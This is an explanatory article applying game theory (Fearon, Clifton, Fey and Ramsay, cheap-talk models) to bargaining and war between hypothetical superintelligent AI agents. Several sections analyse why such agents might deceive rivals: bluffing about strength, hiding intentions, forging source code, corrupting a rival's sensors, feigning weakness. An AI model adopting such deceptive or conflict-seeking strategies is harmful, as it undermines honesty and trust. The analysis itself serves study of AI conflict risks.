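# Deception and Unverifiable Intentions in Bargaining Between Superintelligent Agents

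## What would two superintelligent agents bargain over, and why might they expect a deal?

Bargaining between superintelligent agents is a hypothetical problem in AI safety and game theory. The question is whether two such agents with different goals would strike a deal or fight. "Superintelligent" usually means far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including planning, science and persuasion. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists developed most of the relevant theory for buyers and sellers, and political scientists adapted it to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides poorer. The theory carries over to superintelligent agents fairly easily because the states in those models are already idealised. They have consistent preferences, they calculate well, and no higher authority can enforce contracts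 between them.

Suppose two superintelligent agents, A and B, want different things but need the same resources to get them: energy, matter, land and computing hardware. Neither cares about the other's success for its own sake. Each can seriously damage the other, and no court or government is strong enough to punish either of them, a condition that political scientists call anarchy. They can come into conflict without hating each other. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible (a stock example in the field) may conflict with one that wants thumbtacks simply because both need the same metal. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers such meetings both in the near term, when several artificial general intelligences (AGIs) might emerge at about the same time, and in the far future, between civilisations of them.

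### The bargaining range

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because fighting is destructive even for the winner, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever division of the spoils the war ends in. Wars are often explained by anarchy, meaning that no higher authority prevents states from fighting. Fearon found this inadequate because it explains why states can use force, but not what stopped them from reaching an agreement first.

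His example is two parties who must divide 100 dollars. If they agree on a split, they keep it. Either can choose to fight instead, which costs each side 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, and neither should accept less than 30 in a negotiation. But two fights worth 30 add up to only 60, and a settlement hands out 100. Any split that gives A between 30 and 70 dollars leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting. (At exactly 30 or 70 one of them is indifferent, which is why Fearon gives the range in whole dollars as 31 to 69.)

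The general version is hardly more complicated. Let the prize be worth 1, let p be the chance that A wins a fight, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of fighting to each side. Fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If A's share in a settlement is x, A prefers the settlement when x > p − c_A, and B prefers it when 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B, which rearranges to x < p + c_B. Both conditions hold for every x in the interval

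p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of settlements both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is c_A + c_B, their combined cost of fighting.

A difference in strength shifts the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, but doesn't eliminate it. If A would win nine times in ten and fighting still costs each side 20 dollars, A will insist on at least 70 of the 100 dollars. B will accept whatever it can get, because fighting now has a negative value for it. This is a bad deal for B, but A has no reason to refuse it. The range can be narrow when the costs of fighting are small relative to the stakes. Fearon points out that c measures the damage of war against what a side stands to gain, so two agents disputing most of a galaxy might regard losses that would appal any human government as minor.

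The result rests on three assumptions, some of which apply to artificial minds better than others. The first, which seems safe, is that the sides accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. The second is that the prize is divisible, and energy and matter are easier to divide than a prize like the throne of Spain. Fearon thinks that real indivisibility is rare, since parties can usually add side payments or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

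The remaining assumption is that both sides like a certain half at least as much as a coin toss for all or nothing. This looks less safe to assume of AI than of human leaders. If an agent strictly prefers the certain half, the bargaining range is wider still, and a deal exists even if fighting would waste nothing. A leader who preferred the coin toss would resemble a compulsive gambler, and Fearon doubts that history offers many. But history offers no such evidence about minds that do not yet exist. Clifton lists risk-seeking among the "conflict-prone preferences" that an AI might acquire in training, along with spite, which leads an agent to treat its rival's losses as partly making up for its own. Such preferences narrow the bargaining range from one side or both. Only extreme versions would eliminate it, and Clifton considers those quite unlikely.

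### The case for skipping the fight

Human governments often misjudge wars. Military analysts who share the same facts still disagree about what a new weapon or tactic will do, because the world is too complicated for them. Fearon treats such disagreements as failures of reasoning capacity and leaves them out of his theory of rational war, but they matter a great deal in practice. If both sides in the 100-dollar dispute feel certain of victory, each values the fight at 80 dollars and no split can satisfy both.

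The optimistic argument starts from the premise that superintelligences should suffer much less from this weakness. If both agents can predict who would win a war, they would learn nothing new from fighting it and would destroy part of the prize, so they may as well divide the prize according to the forecast. This division always falls within the bargaining range, since p is between p − c_A and p + c_B whatever the costs are.

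The essayist Scott Alexander takes the idea further in a story where humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. War could wipe out either one. It would also divert resources from paperclips and thumbtacks to weapons, it might leave the winner too weak to face a third party, and a desperate loser might destroy what they were fighting over. A treaty that gives each AI half the universe would avoid all this, but Alexander thinks they could do better by merging, a deal known as a value handshake. If both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they can rewrite themselves as a single agent that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The merged agent can use each resource for whichever product it suits best, without trading, and it presents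 a united front to outsiders.

The two AIs would have to set the terms of the merger carefully. Suppose the merged AI maximises 0.6 times the paperclip AI's utility function (the formula that scores outcomes by how much it likes them) plus 0.4 times the thumbtack AI's. If each additional item raises the score of the AI that wants it by the same amount, and a paperclip and a thumbtack take the same amount of metal, this weighted sum is highest when all the metal becomes paperclips and the thumbtack AI gets nothing. The two would therefore need to negotiate weights or rules that deliver the shares they agreed on, which very capable agents could presumably do.

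A more serious limit is that Alexander assumes the merging superintelligences trust each other and both know and agree on the odds. Clifton treats the handshake as a way to make a treaty credible. The two sides build a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty, so no party with a motive to break it remains. This helps agents that have already agreed on terms, but they must first learn enough about each other to reach that agreement, and each must make sure that its rival hands over everything it owns.

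### The claim that advanced agents will always fight

In June 2017 an online discussion about self-modifying AI reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It grew out of *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a mathematical note on when a program can safely accept another program as its successor. The opening post argued that trusting a successor and cooperating with a stranger are both hard because no agent can fully understand another one as powerful and complex as itself.

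One participant thought that an agent would know the goals of another agent it had created, but not those of a stranger. A stranger could state its goals and send its source code as proof, but the code could be fake, and the more advanced the agents were, the harder it would be for either to prove anything to the other. Each would keep suspecting a trick, and its safest course would be to destroy the other. The participant concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, while admitting that this was too strong and that two copies of the same program might be an exception.

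The claim that the possibility of forged code leads to war is too strong, because distrust alone does not eliminate the bargaining range. Even if B should disregard any code A sends and disbelieves everything A says, fighting is still worth only 30 dollars to B, so B still prefers a certain 50 dollars. Distrust leads to war only if it lowers the value of the deal to B, for instance because A might accept the split and attack anyway, or use the peace to build up its strength. Both are possible, and the later argument depends on them, but the possibility of forged code does not establish either one.

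Another participant replied that because war destroys resources, agents fight only when they disagree about who would win, which means at least one of them holds a false belief that harms it. Sufficiently rational agents would agree on the forecast and trade in proportion to it. Humans may be unable to think of a way to arrange the trade when messages are so easy to fake, but superintelligences would have every reason to look for one, and the participant expected them to find it.

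A reader of Fearon objected to the reply about waste. Fearon concluded that rational states go to war essentially because they either have private information they have reason to misrepresent or cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. The reply had not addressed the second problem. The reader granted that this might be fair for superintelligences, though nobody had shown that great intelligence brings the ability to make binding promises. The first problem was harder to set aside. An agent that might have to fight benefits from exaggerating its strength and determination, because a rival that believes the exaggeration will settle for less. The agents could agree to exchange information before they bargain, but doubts serious enough to make them fight may also be serious enough to make them refuse the exchange.

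The same reader noticed that the theory treats each side as a single decision-maker. In a real state, the people who choose war may collect most of the gains and leave the costs to everyone else, so a war can happen even though the state as a whole loses. Fearon believes this matters a good deal in practice, although he leaves it out of his model. A superintelligence made of many parts could have the same problem.

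One optimist argued that if war with a paperclip AI would destroy a quantity X of resources, it is better to merge with it and spend half of X on paperclips. A sceptic answered that this rewards the paperclip AI for making war more destructive, so it will arm before it negotiates. The sceptic is right about the incentive. Under the formula, if A finds a way to raise B's cost of fighting from 20 dollars to 40, the most that B will concede rises from 70 dollars to 90. The optimistic reply was that A need not build the weapon, because the bargain will already take into account what A could have built. But B can only take that into account if it knows what A can build, and A wants B to believe it can build the largest weapon possible.

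Some of the optimists fell back on defining "rational" so that it excludes agents that predictably miss a gain they could both have had. The word can be used that way, but then calling agents rational assumes the outcome that the argument was supposed to prove. The optimists also conceded that bargaining between AIs is very hard, that it would probably involve all sorts of deception, and that there had been almost no progress in a decade.

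### Private information, intentions and commitment

Game theorists usually ask only whether the agents' strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by departing alone, given its beliefs. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. Suppose, in the 100-dollar dispute, that a surprise attack wins 80 percent of the time. The attack is worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 dollars, which beats the 50 from an even split. Two agents that both plan to respect the split are therefore not in equilibrium, since either would gain by striking first. No other split helps, because none gives both agents at least 60 dollars. The agents in this example know everything about each other and would both prefer peace, but they lack commitment, meaning a binding restriction on an agent's own future choices.

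Private information is something one agent knows and its rival does not, such as its strength, its goals or its willingness to fight. Theorists call the private facts that affect payoffs the agent's type, and they treat the type as drawn from a distribution that both sides know. For example, B's cost of fighting might be 20 dollars or 5 dollars with equal probability, and only B knows which. Offering B 35 dollars is then a gamble for A. B will accept if its cost is high, because fighting is worth only 30 dollars to it, and refuse if its cost is low, because fighting is worth 45.

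Intentions are what an agent wants and plans to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. Capabilities such as factories and weapons occupy space and use power, but a plan to break a treaty in ten years may leave no trace outside the mind that holds it, and an outsider may find an artificial mind hard to read even with access to its internals. An agent can also use information warfare, which means deliberately influencing what a rival observes and believes. This includes concealing evidence, forging it, as with the fake source code in the 2017 discussion, and corrupting the rival's sensors. An agent that can forecast a war accurately may also be able to predict which forgeries its opponent would believe.

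### Three causes of costly conflict

Clifton, who works on conflict between AI systems at the Center on Long-Term Risk, adapts Fearon's list to AGIs. He defines a costly conflict as an outcome for which there is an alternative that all the agents involved would have preferred. He counts agents as rational if they maximise expected utility, which means weighing how much they like each possible result by how likely they think it is. He traces costly conflict between rational agents to three causes.

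- **Private information that agents do not disclose.** An agent may be unable to reveal its strength or resolve in a form that others can check, or it may have reasons not to. Its rival then has to guess, and may rationally risk a fight on the chance that the other side gives in cheaply.
- **Inability to commit to a peaceful settlement.** One agent expects another to become much stronger soon, and attacks now because the other cannot bind itself to stay weak or to pay compensation later. Lotteries run into the same difficulty: two factions might agree to draw lots for a holy site, but once the draw is over, nothing except a prior commitment keeps the loser from fighting.
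- **Miscoordination.** Peaceful equilibria exist, and the agents still miss them. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, both may think it likely enough that the other will swerve, and so neither does. Agents that bind themselves in advance to incompatible demands can crash in a similar way.

One cause can shade into another, but the list is meant to be complete apart from a few implausible exceptions, and Clifton argues for this informally. A 2010 theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers agents that have no secrets, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can settle matters by a shared lottery. Such agents can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must have secrets, be unable to make such commitments, or lack a workable lottery.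 The only other possibility is that a good equilibrium exists and the agents fail to reach it.

Clifton departs most from Fearon on the last possibility. Fearon assumes that the two sides will find an efficient equilibrium whenever there is one. Maximising expected utility does not guarantee this, since an agent can respond sensibly to a mistaken guess about what the other will do. Clifton also drops indivisible prizes from the main list. He argues that if no side payment could make up for losing the prize, a fight over it is not wasteful by the agents' own standards, even if it looks terrible to everyone else.

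## Why can private information alone make bargaining fail?

Suppose A and B would keep any promise, can divide the prize as finely as they like, and know that some split would leave both better off than fighting. They may still fight if A does not know how little B would accept. Fearon shows this with a simple negotiation in which A makes a single demand for a share x of the prize, and B either accepts the remaining 1 − x or fights.

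If A knew B's cost of fighting, it would demand p + c_B, the top of the bargaining range, and B would accept. Bargaining can fail when only B knows this cost.

### The best demand carries a risk

Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a fight (p = 0.5). Fighting costs A 0.1, and B's cost, c_B, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.4. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to A and 0.5 − c_B to B. If A demands x, B gets 1 − x by accepting, so B refuses when c_B is below x − 0.5. For demands between 0.5 and 0.9, the chance of refusal is (x − 0.5)/0.4.

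A can guarantee peace by demanding 0.5, but its expected payoff is higher if it demands somewhat more. If A raises its demand from x by a small amount d, it gains d if B still accepts, which has a probability of about (0.9 − x)/0.4. The increase also has a probability of d/0.4 of turning an acceptance into a refusal, in which case A loses x − 0.4, because it gets only 0.4 from fighting. Raising the demand therefore increases A's expected payoff as long as 0.9 − x is larger than x − 0.4. The two are equal at x = 0.65, which is A's best demand. B refuses it if its cost of fighting is below 0.15, so the probability of conflict is 0.15/0.4, or 3/8.

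A expects 5/8 × 0.65 + 3/8 × 0.4, or about 0.556, from this demand, compared with 0.5 from the safe one. To gain less than 0.06 on average, it accepts a 3/8 chance of a fight that neither side wants. Fighting wastes about 0.066 on average across the two agents, which is more than A gains. A has still calculated correctly, because a larger demand gets it a better share if B accepts but makes B more likely to refuse, and with these numbers the better share is worth some risk of refusal.

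The same reasoning works for other numbers. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C, and A's best demand is below the limit of 1, the chance of conflict is 1/2 − c_A/(2C), which doesn't depend on p. This chance falls to zero when A's cost is at least C and approaches one half as A's cost approaches zero. Fearon proves for a broad family of distributions that the risk is always positive when A's cost is small enough. This is worrying for agents disputing something so large that a war's damage would be small by comparison.

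It also refutes the claim from the 2017 discussion that agents fight only when they disagree about who would win. A and B agree exactly on the odds here. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had made a similar claim about states, that they are very unlikely to fight if they agree on their relative power, and Fearon uses the model against him. What A and B need to agree on is a split, and for that A needs some idea of B's cost as well as the odds. (A could ask, but a B with a high cost would claim to have a low one.)

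### Every procedure at once

Superintelligent agents would presumably think of better ways to negotiate than a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. They could exchange thousands of offers, or build an arbitrator together and let it question them separately. Nobody could check all the possible procedures one by one. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay dealt with them all together using the revelation principle, a theorem the economist Roger Myerson had stated in 1979.

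Any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure can be reproduced by a machine to which each side privately reports its type, and which then carries out the moves that type would have made. Lying to the machine has the same effect as imitating another type in the original procedure, and no agent would have gained by that because the original strategies were in equilibrium. Honest reports are therefore also an equilibrium, and they lead to the same outcome. In the example, B would report its cost, and the machine would declare a fight if the reported cost was below 0.15 and otherwise give B 0.35. If B's cost is 0.3, it gets 0.35 by telling the truth and only 0.2 by claiming a cost of 0.1.

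This is useful mostly for proving that something is impossible. If no machine of this kind can guarantee peace while making honesty worthwhile, then no procedure can, because any procedure that did would have a matching machine. Fey and Ramsay add a requirement that comes from anarchy, which they call voluntary agreements. Each side can always fight if it expects to do better that way than under the proposed settlement, even after seeing the terms and drawing conclusions from them about its rival.

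When the agents are uncertain only about each other's costs, an arbitrator can always prevent a fight by proposing to divide the prize according to the known odds, p to A and 1 − p to B. Both accept, since this split lies in the bargaining range whatever their costs are. In the example, the arbitrator proposes an even split.

Fey and Ramsay also show that if peace is guaranteed and both sides' costs of fighting could be as low as zero, each side's expected share must equal its chance of winning. A type with a low cost of fighting then gets no more than a type with a high cost. This is because the cost affects an agent's payoff only if there is a fight. If peace is certain and one type gets better terms than another, the type with worse terms can copy the other's behaviour without risk. An agent with a low cost of fighting can therefore do better than one with a high cost only in an equilibrium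 where war sometimes happens.

For agents that know little about each other's goals this is fairly encouraging. Because c is measured relative to the stakes, not knowing how much a rival wants the prize is the same, mathematically, as not knowing its cost of fighting. Two agents with mysterious goals but well-known strength could settle by the odds. (This assumes that the rival will keep the settlement, which may itself depend on its goals.)

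### Who chooses the procedure?

A gets 0.5 from the arbitrator's even split and 0.556 from making its own demand, so it would not choose arbitration if it could decide how to negotiate.

*Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel, 2019) studies this choice for disputes where only one side has private information. It finds that the uninformed side can do no better than make its best take-it-or-leave-it demand. No sequence of offers and counteroffers, even with added messages or random moves, would raise A's expected payoff above 0.556. The agent with the power to choose would therefore turn down a procedure that guarantees peace, even though one is available.

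They also proved that if neither side randomises and the procedure involves no chance events, even an elaborate negotiation has the same outcome as some take-it-or-leave-it demand, though not necessarily the one A would have chosen. All the types that settle must receive the same terms, since otherwise some would copy others to get better ones. The types that find those terms worse than fighting will fight.

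Suppose, for instance, that A and B each name a share at the same moment and fight if the two claims add up to more than 1. With the numbers above, in one equilibrium A claims 0.5 and B always settles for the other half. In another, A claims 0.65 and the chance of conflict is again 3/8. In a third, A claims 0.8, which B accepts only if its cost is at least 0.3, so they fight three times out of four. A gains nothing by lowering its claim, because the types of B that would fight claim the whole prize. The procedure is the same in all three equilibria, and the risk depends on what the agents expect of each other.

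Fey and Kenkel found no statistically significant link between issuing an ultimatum and going to war in historical crises. This fits their theory, which implies that states choosing their bargaining procedures well would run the same risk of war with or without an ultimatum, but finding no correlation is weak support for any theory. Their theorems also assume that nothing the agents do while bargaining changes what a war would be worth, so the theorems don't cover an agent that uses the talks to build weapons or prepare a surprise attack.

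### When strength is the secret

Doubt about strength is more dangerous, because B's strength affects what fighting is worth to A as well as to B. Fey and Ramsay prove that in this case, no bargaining procedure in which agreements are voluntary can guarantee peace if the losses from fighting are small enough.

Each agent is strong or weak with equal probability, and only it knows which. A strong agent beats a weak one with probability 0.8, two agents of equal strength each win with probability 0.5, and fighting reduces each agent's payoff by c. A strong agent is equally likely to face a weak rival or a strong one, so its overall chance of winning is the average of 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.65, and it expects 0.65 − c from fighting. The same calculation gives a weak agent 0.35 − c.

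Now suppose that some procedure guarantees peace. Since nobody ever fights under it, strength affects nothing except how an agent chooses to behave, and a weak agent can behave exactly like a strong one. Both types of A must therefore get the same average share, or one of them would imitate the other. The strong type won't take part for less than 0.65 − c on average, so every type of A must get at least that much. The same is true of B. The two average shares add up to 1, which means that

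2 × (0.65 − c) ≤ 1,

and so c must be at least 0.15. If it is, an even split works, because a strong agent expects no more than 0.5 from fighting. If c is smaller, no procedure can rule out conflict.

Bargaining can fail even though both agents know that, whatever their strengths, some settlement would be better for both than fighting. Any split close to half and half beats fighting when two strong agents meet, and any split close to 80–20 does when a strong agent meets a weak one. If their strengths were visible, they would never fight. But when strength is private, a strong agent must be offered a share that reflects the chance that its rival is weak, and a weak agent can pose as strong to get the same share. The prize is too small to give every agent that much.

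Below the threshold, a procedure can still let the agents settle most of the time. Let c be 0.1, and suppose that each agent announces whether it is strong. Two agents that announce weakness split the prize evenly, an agent that announces strength gets 0.7 against one that announces weakness, and two that announce strength fight. A weak agent that tells the truth gets 0.5 against a weak rival and 0.3 against a strong one, an average of 0.4. If it bluffs, it gets 0.7 from a weak rival but must fight a strong one, which is worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the average is again 0.4. Since a weak agent does no better by bluffing, honesty is an equilibrium. The agents then fight only when both are strong, one time in four, but without that fight every weak agent would bluff.

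An outsider could remove the need for fighting by adding to the prize. With c at 0.1, an extra 0.1 would be enough, because each side could then have 0.55, which is what a strong agent expects from war. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a superpower or an international organisation might provide this subsidy in disputes between states. They point out that the subsidy could approach the value of the whole prize when the losses from war are small. Two superintelligences disputing most of the resources within reach may not find anyone able to provide it.

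A binding agreement to accept an arbitrator's decision wouldn't remove the threshold, because a strong agent would refuse to sign if it expected less than 0.65 − c from the arbitrator. The agreement would work if the agents signed it before either knew its own strength, since each would then expect only 0.5 − c from fighting and would accept half. But agents that meet as fully developed rivals presumably know how strong they are.

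The theorem leaves some room for optimism about superintelligence. If a strong agent beats a weak one with probability 0.5 + d, a strong agent that can't tell which it faces wins with probability 0.5 + d/2, and an even split guarantees peace as long as the cost of fighting, c, is at least d/2. If agents could estimate each other's strength closely from outside, d would be small, and even a fairly low cost of fighting would be enough to guarantee peace. Superintelligence might reduce the remaining uncertainty, but it might also make agents better at hiding their strength.

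The choice of bargaining procedure also matters. Fey and Ramsay discuss an earlier model in which only B knows the odds and A makes a single demand. If A's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, some procedure guarantees peace when the combined cost of fighting is at least 0.2. With a single demand, A chooses to avoid all risk of war only when the combined cost is at least 0.4. If the cost is between 0.2 and 0.4, any war would result from the procedure they chose.

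All these results assume that an agent of any type can pass for any other type. An agent that could prove its strength would not have to accept the same terms as bluffers, which is why verifiable and conditional disclosure get so much attention in the literature on conflict between AIs.

### The buyer and the seller

Fey and Ramsay built on a result about trade that Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983. In that result, a seller and a buyer each know only their own value for an object. If the possible values overlap, so that either might value the object more, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can make them trade in exactly the cases where the buyer values it more. Each side has a reason to misstate its value to get a better price, so some worthwhile trades fall through.

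The buyer and seller are unsure whether a trade would benefit them both. If everyone knows that the buyer values the object more, private information need not prevent a trade, because both would accept a fixed price between the highest value the seller could place on the object and the lowest the buyer could. A and B seem to be in this easier position. War always wastes something, so they know from the start that a deal would benefit them both.

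When only costs are uncertain, dividing the prize according to the odds of winning satisfies both sides, as the fixed price did. The toughest possible A has no cost of fighting and insists on p, the toughest possible B insists on 1 − p, and these claims add up to exactly the whole prize. When strength is uncertain, the toughest A and the toughest B may each expect a weak opponent. In the example, each insists on 0.65 − c, and these claims add up to more than 1 if c is below 0.15. No fixed division can then satisfy both, even if they know that agreement would produce a gain, because their expectations about the odds are incompatible.

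### Would ideal reasoners agree on who would win?

The optimistic argument for superintelligent peace relied on both agents making the same forecast. This assumption has a respectable basis in theory, since Fearon cites the economist John Harsanyi for the principle that two rational agents with the same information should assign the same probability to an uncertain event. Such agents have a "common prior", meaning they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since.

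In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved from this that if two such agents have different estimates of an event's probability, those estimates can't be common knowledge. (Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.) People often summarise the theorem by saying that rational agents cannot agree to disagree.

In the example above, two strong agents have a common prior and reason perfectly, yet each believes that it will win with probability 0.65, so their estimates add up to 1.3. Aumann's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies when the estimates are common knowledge, and here neither agent knows the other's. If both could honestly announce 0.65, each would realise that the other was strong and revise its estimate to 0.5. But a weak agent, whose honest estimate is 0.35, would also like to announce 0.65, because each side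 benefits from being overestimated. This incentive makes it difficult for bargaining agents to make their estimates common knowledge.

The common prior is a strong assumption for minds built by different civilisations or companies. Probability theory describes how an agent should revise its beliefs, but doesn't require two agents to start with the same ones. If A expects to win with probability p and B expects to win with probability r, no split satisfies both once p + r − 1 exceeds their combined cost of fighting. Agents with different priors could be in this position even after sharing every fact they had, and could go to war as a result, whether or not one calls that irrational.

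When human leaders disagree about who would win a war, it is hard to tell whether the cause is private information or poor reasoning. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 1. Fearon attributes much of this disagreement to private information. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own untested army. It could hardly have convinced the Russians of this by telling them.

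Yet Fearon doubted that secrets about strength explain many wars. If they did, leaders who met unexpected resistance in a crisis should sometimes have concluded that the other side was stronger than they thought and lowered their estimate of their own chance of winning. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often do revise their view of how willing a rival is to fight. A superintelligent agent would presumably infer strength from resistance. Political scientists later disagreed about whether that inference would be enough to prevent war.

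### Mutual optimism

Blainey argued that war breaks out when both sides have high hopes of it, an explanation called mutual optimism. In 2007, before their work on bargaining procedures, Fey and Ramsay argued that rational agents could not go to war for this reason. If each side sees that the other is willing to fight, each should suspect that the other knows something it doesn't, and become less confident.

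Private information can prevent a deal in the same way that it can prevent a bet on dice. Suppose two players each roll a die in private, then decide whether to bet, at a small cost, that their number is higher. A player with a one can't win, so they decline. A player with a two could only beat a one, so they decline too. The same reasoning applies to each higher number, until a player with a six can expect to face only another six, so nobody bets.

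In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2010) replied that war differs from a bet because anyone can decline a bet. In the models of the 2007 article, either side can secure peace by choosing to negotiate, and the terms don't depend on how the two sides behaved in the crisis. They give an example where the settlement awards one side 4/5 and the other 1/5, although each would get 1/4 from war. The second side would rather fight, but the first declines and keeps its 4/5. Both sides have complete information in this example, so they cannot have reached peace by revising their optimism.

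## Why would an agent deceive a rival it wants to deal with?

Fearon explains why B might not tell A the truth, even when both want to avoid a fight and would fight only because A doesn't know what B would accept. B also wants the largest share it can get, and a lie that makes war slightly more likely may be worth telling if it improves the terms enough.

An agent may deceive a rival for three reasons. It may exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight, so that the rival concedes more now or leaves it alone later. It may hide its strength, because a rival that knew about it could prepare or strike first. It may also hide its goals, because a rival that knew them might attack before the agent was ready. An agent can have all three motives at once, although no single false impression would serve them all.

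### Why free announcements fail

Cheap talk consists of messages that nobody can check and whose sending does not itself lower the sender's payoff. Fearon adds it to his bargaining model by letting B announce anything it likes before A makes its demand.

In the earlier example, A and B were equally likely to win, fighting cost A 0.1, and B's cost was somewhere between 0 and 0.4. Suppose B announces whether its cost is above or below 0.2, and A believes it. A's best demand is 0.55 if B claims a low cost and 0.7 if B admits to a high one. A high-cost B gets 0.45 by lying and 0.3 by telling the truth, so it lies. (If B's cost is below 0.05, it will refuse either demand and doesn't care what A believes.) Since B claims a low cost whatever its cost is, A learns nothing from the announcement and goes back to demanding 0.65, with the same 3/8 chance of a fight.

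Fearon proves that in every equilibrium where A doesn't choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. The result can change if B must give something up to make the announcement, or if the agents will meet often enough that a liar would lose a valuable reputation.

His main historical example is the crisis of July 1914. Germany had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia and had to guess whether Russia would fight. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia had reason to make such a threat whether or not it meant to fight. The German chancellor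 also worried that Britain and France might promise to support Russia merely to avoid alienating it. Incentives to bluff may not be the whole explanation, since leaders who wanted to go ahead would also have found reasons to dismiss the warnings.

### How much can a free message reveal?

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a more general case in which the two sides' interests partly agree. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects both.

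Course slides from Duke University (2025) describe a manager who knows how much a company should invest. The right amount, m, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The shareholders want the investment, y, to equal m, but the manager enjoys running a large company and wants m + b, where the bias b measures their conflict of interest. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between y and the amount it wants.

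The manager can't credibly report an exact figure, because if the shareholders believed his reports, he would add b to each one. But he may be able to answer a vaguer question honestly, such as whether m is low or high. Suppose he reports only which of several intervals m falls in, and the shareholders invest the amount at the middle of that interval. If m is on the boundary between two intervals, he must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other, so his preferred investment, m + b, must be halfway between the two midpoints.

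Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, works through the algebra for a version where the receiver has the bias. With a biased sender, the same steps show that each interval must be longer than the previous one by 4b. If the first has length L, the total length of N intervals is

NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

L has to be positive, so N distinct messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

A bias of 0.1 allows two messages, with the boundary at 0.3. The shareholders invest 0.15 if the manager reports that m is below 0.3, and 0.65 if he reports that it is above. When m is exactly 0.3, he wants them to invest 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages. Once the bias reaches 0.25, two messages are no longer possible, and he can't tell the shareholders anything useful. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist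 and supplied a correct one.

The manager's incentive to exaggerate hurts him as well as the shareholders. With a bias of 0.1 and two messages, his average loss is about 0.041. If he could commit to reporting m exactly, his loss would be 0.01, because the investment would always be 0.1 below what he wanted. But once he knows m, he is tempted to inflate it, and the shareholders know this.

The wording of the messages doesn't matter as long as both sides understand the code. Dean points out that the sender could use the names of football teams. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores it. Two agents from different civilisations might therefore have enough in common to exchange useful information but fail to because each expects the other's messages to be meaningless.

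MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) describes three special cases. If the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, complete honesty is an equilibrium. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both sides what they would get from babbling, where messages carry no information. If the sender wants the same action whatever it knows, it must be indifferent between all the messages it sends in equilibrium.

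The last case is closest to Fearon's. Bargaining agents share an interest in avoiding war, but B wants A to demand as little as possible whether B's cost of fighting is high or low. If different messages led to different demands, every B willing to settle would send the message that led to the smallest demand, so even a vague answer from B isn't credible. The manager's vague answer can be credible because what he wants depends on m.

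Free messages can still help agents coordinate when none of them gains by lying. Dean gives the example of villagers who can catch an animal only if all of them hunt. Success is worth 1 to each villager, but each has a private cost of hunting, which may be slightly above 1. Without communication, nobody hunts, because each villager worries that another will stay home. Only those with fairly low costs would be willing to go, which makes the others even less willing. If all of them first say yes or no, those with costs up to 1 can say yes, and then hunt if everyone else also said yes. A villager whose cost is above 1 would only lose by saying yes falsely.

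### Feigning weakness

A strong agent that expects to fight may want its rival to underestimate it. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) begins with the example of China in the autumn of 1950. United Nations forces had defeated the North Korean army, and the American government had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel or continue north and unify Korea. China wanted them to stop, but did surprisingly little to show it was willing to fight. It sent somewhat contradictory messages through a diplomat whom the Americans distrusted, made no visible preparations for air raids on Beijing, and appeared to send only a token force of volunteers.

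By late November China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, but the American command estimated the force at no more than about 70,000, against more than 440,000 UN troops. The Chinese soldiers hid themselves and their equipment during the day. If they had to march in daylight, they stood still whenever an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. The UN offensive that began on 24 November collapsed under a Chinese counterattack.

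The strategist Thomas Schelling had found this secrecy hard to explain, since an open deployment might have persuaded the UN forces to stop. Slantchev argues that it would also have exposed the Chinese army to a much stronger air force and given the Americans a reason to send reinforcements. Showing its strength would have improved China's chance of preventing a war, but made the war harder to win if it came anyway.

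In one model, A knows whether it is strong or weak and demands a share of the prize. B can accept or fight, and if it decides to fight, it can first spend resources to prepare. Preparation is worth the resources only if A is strong.

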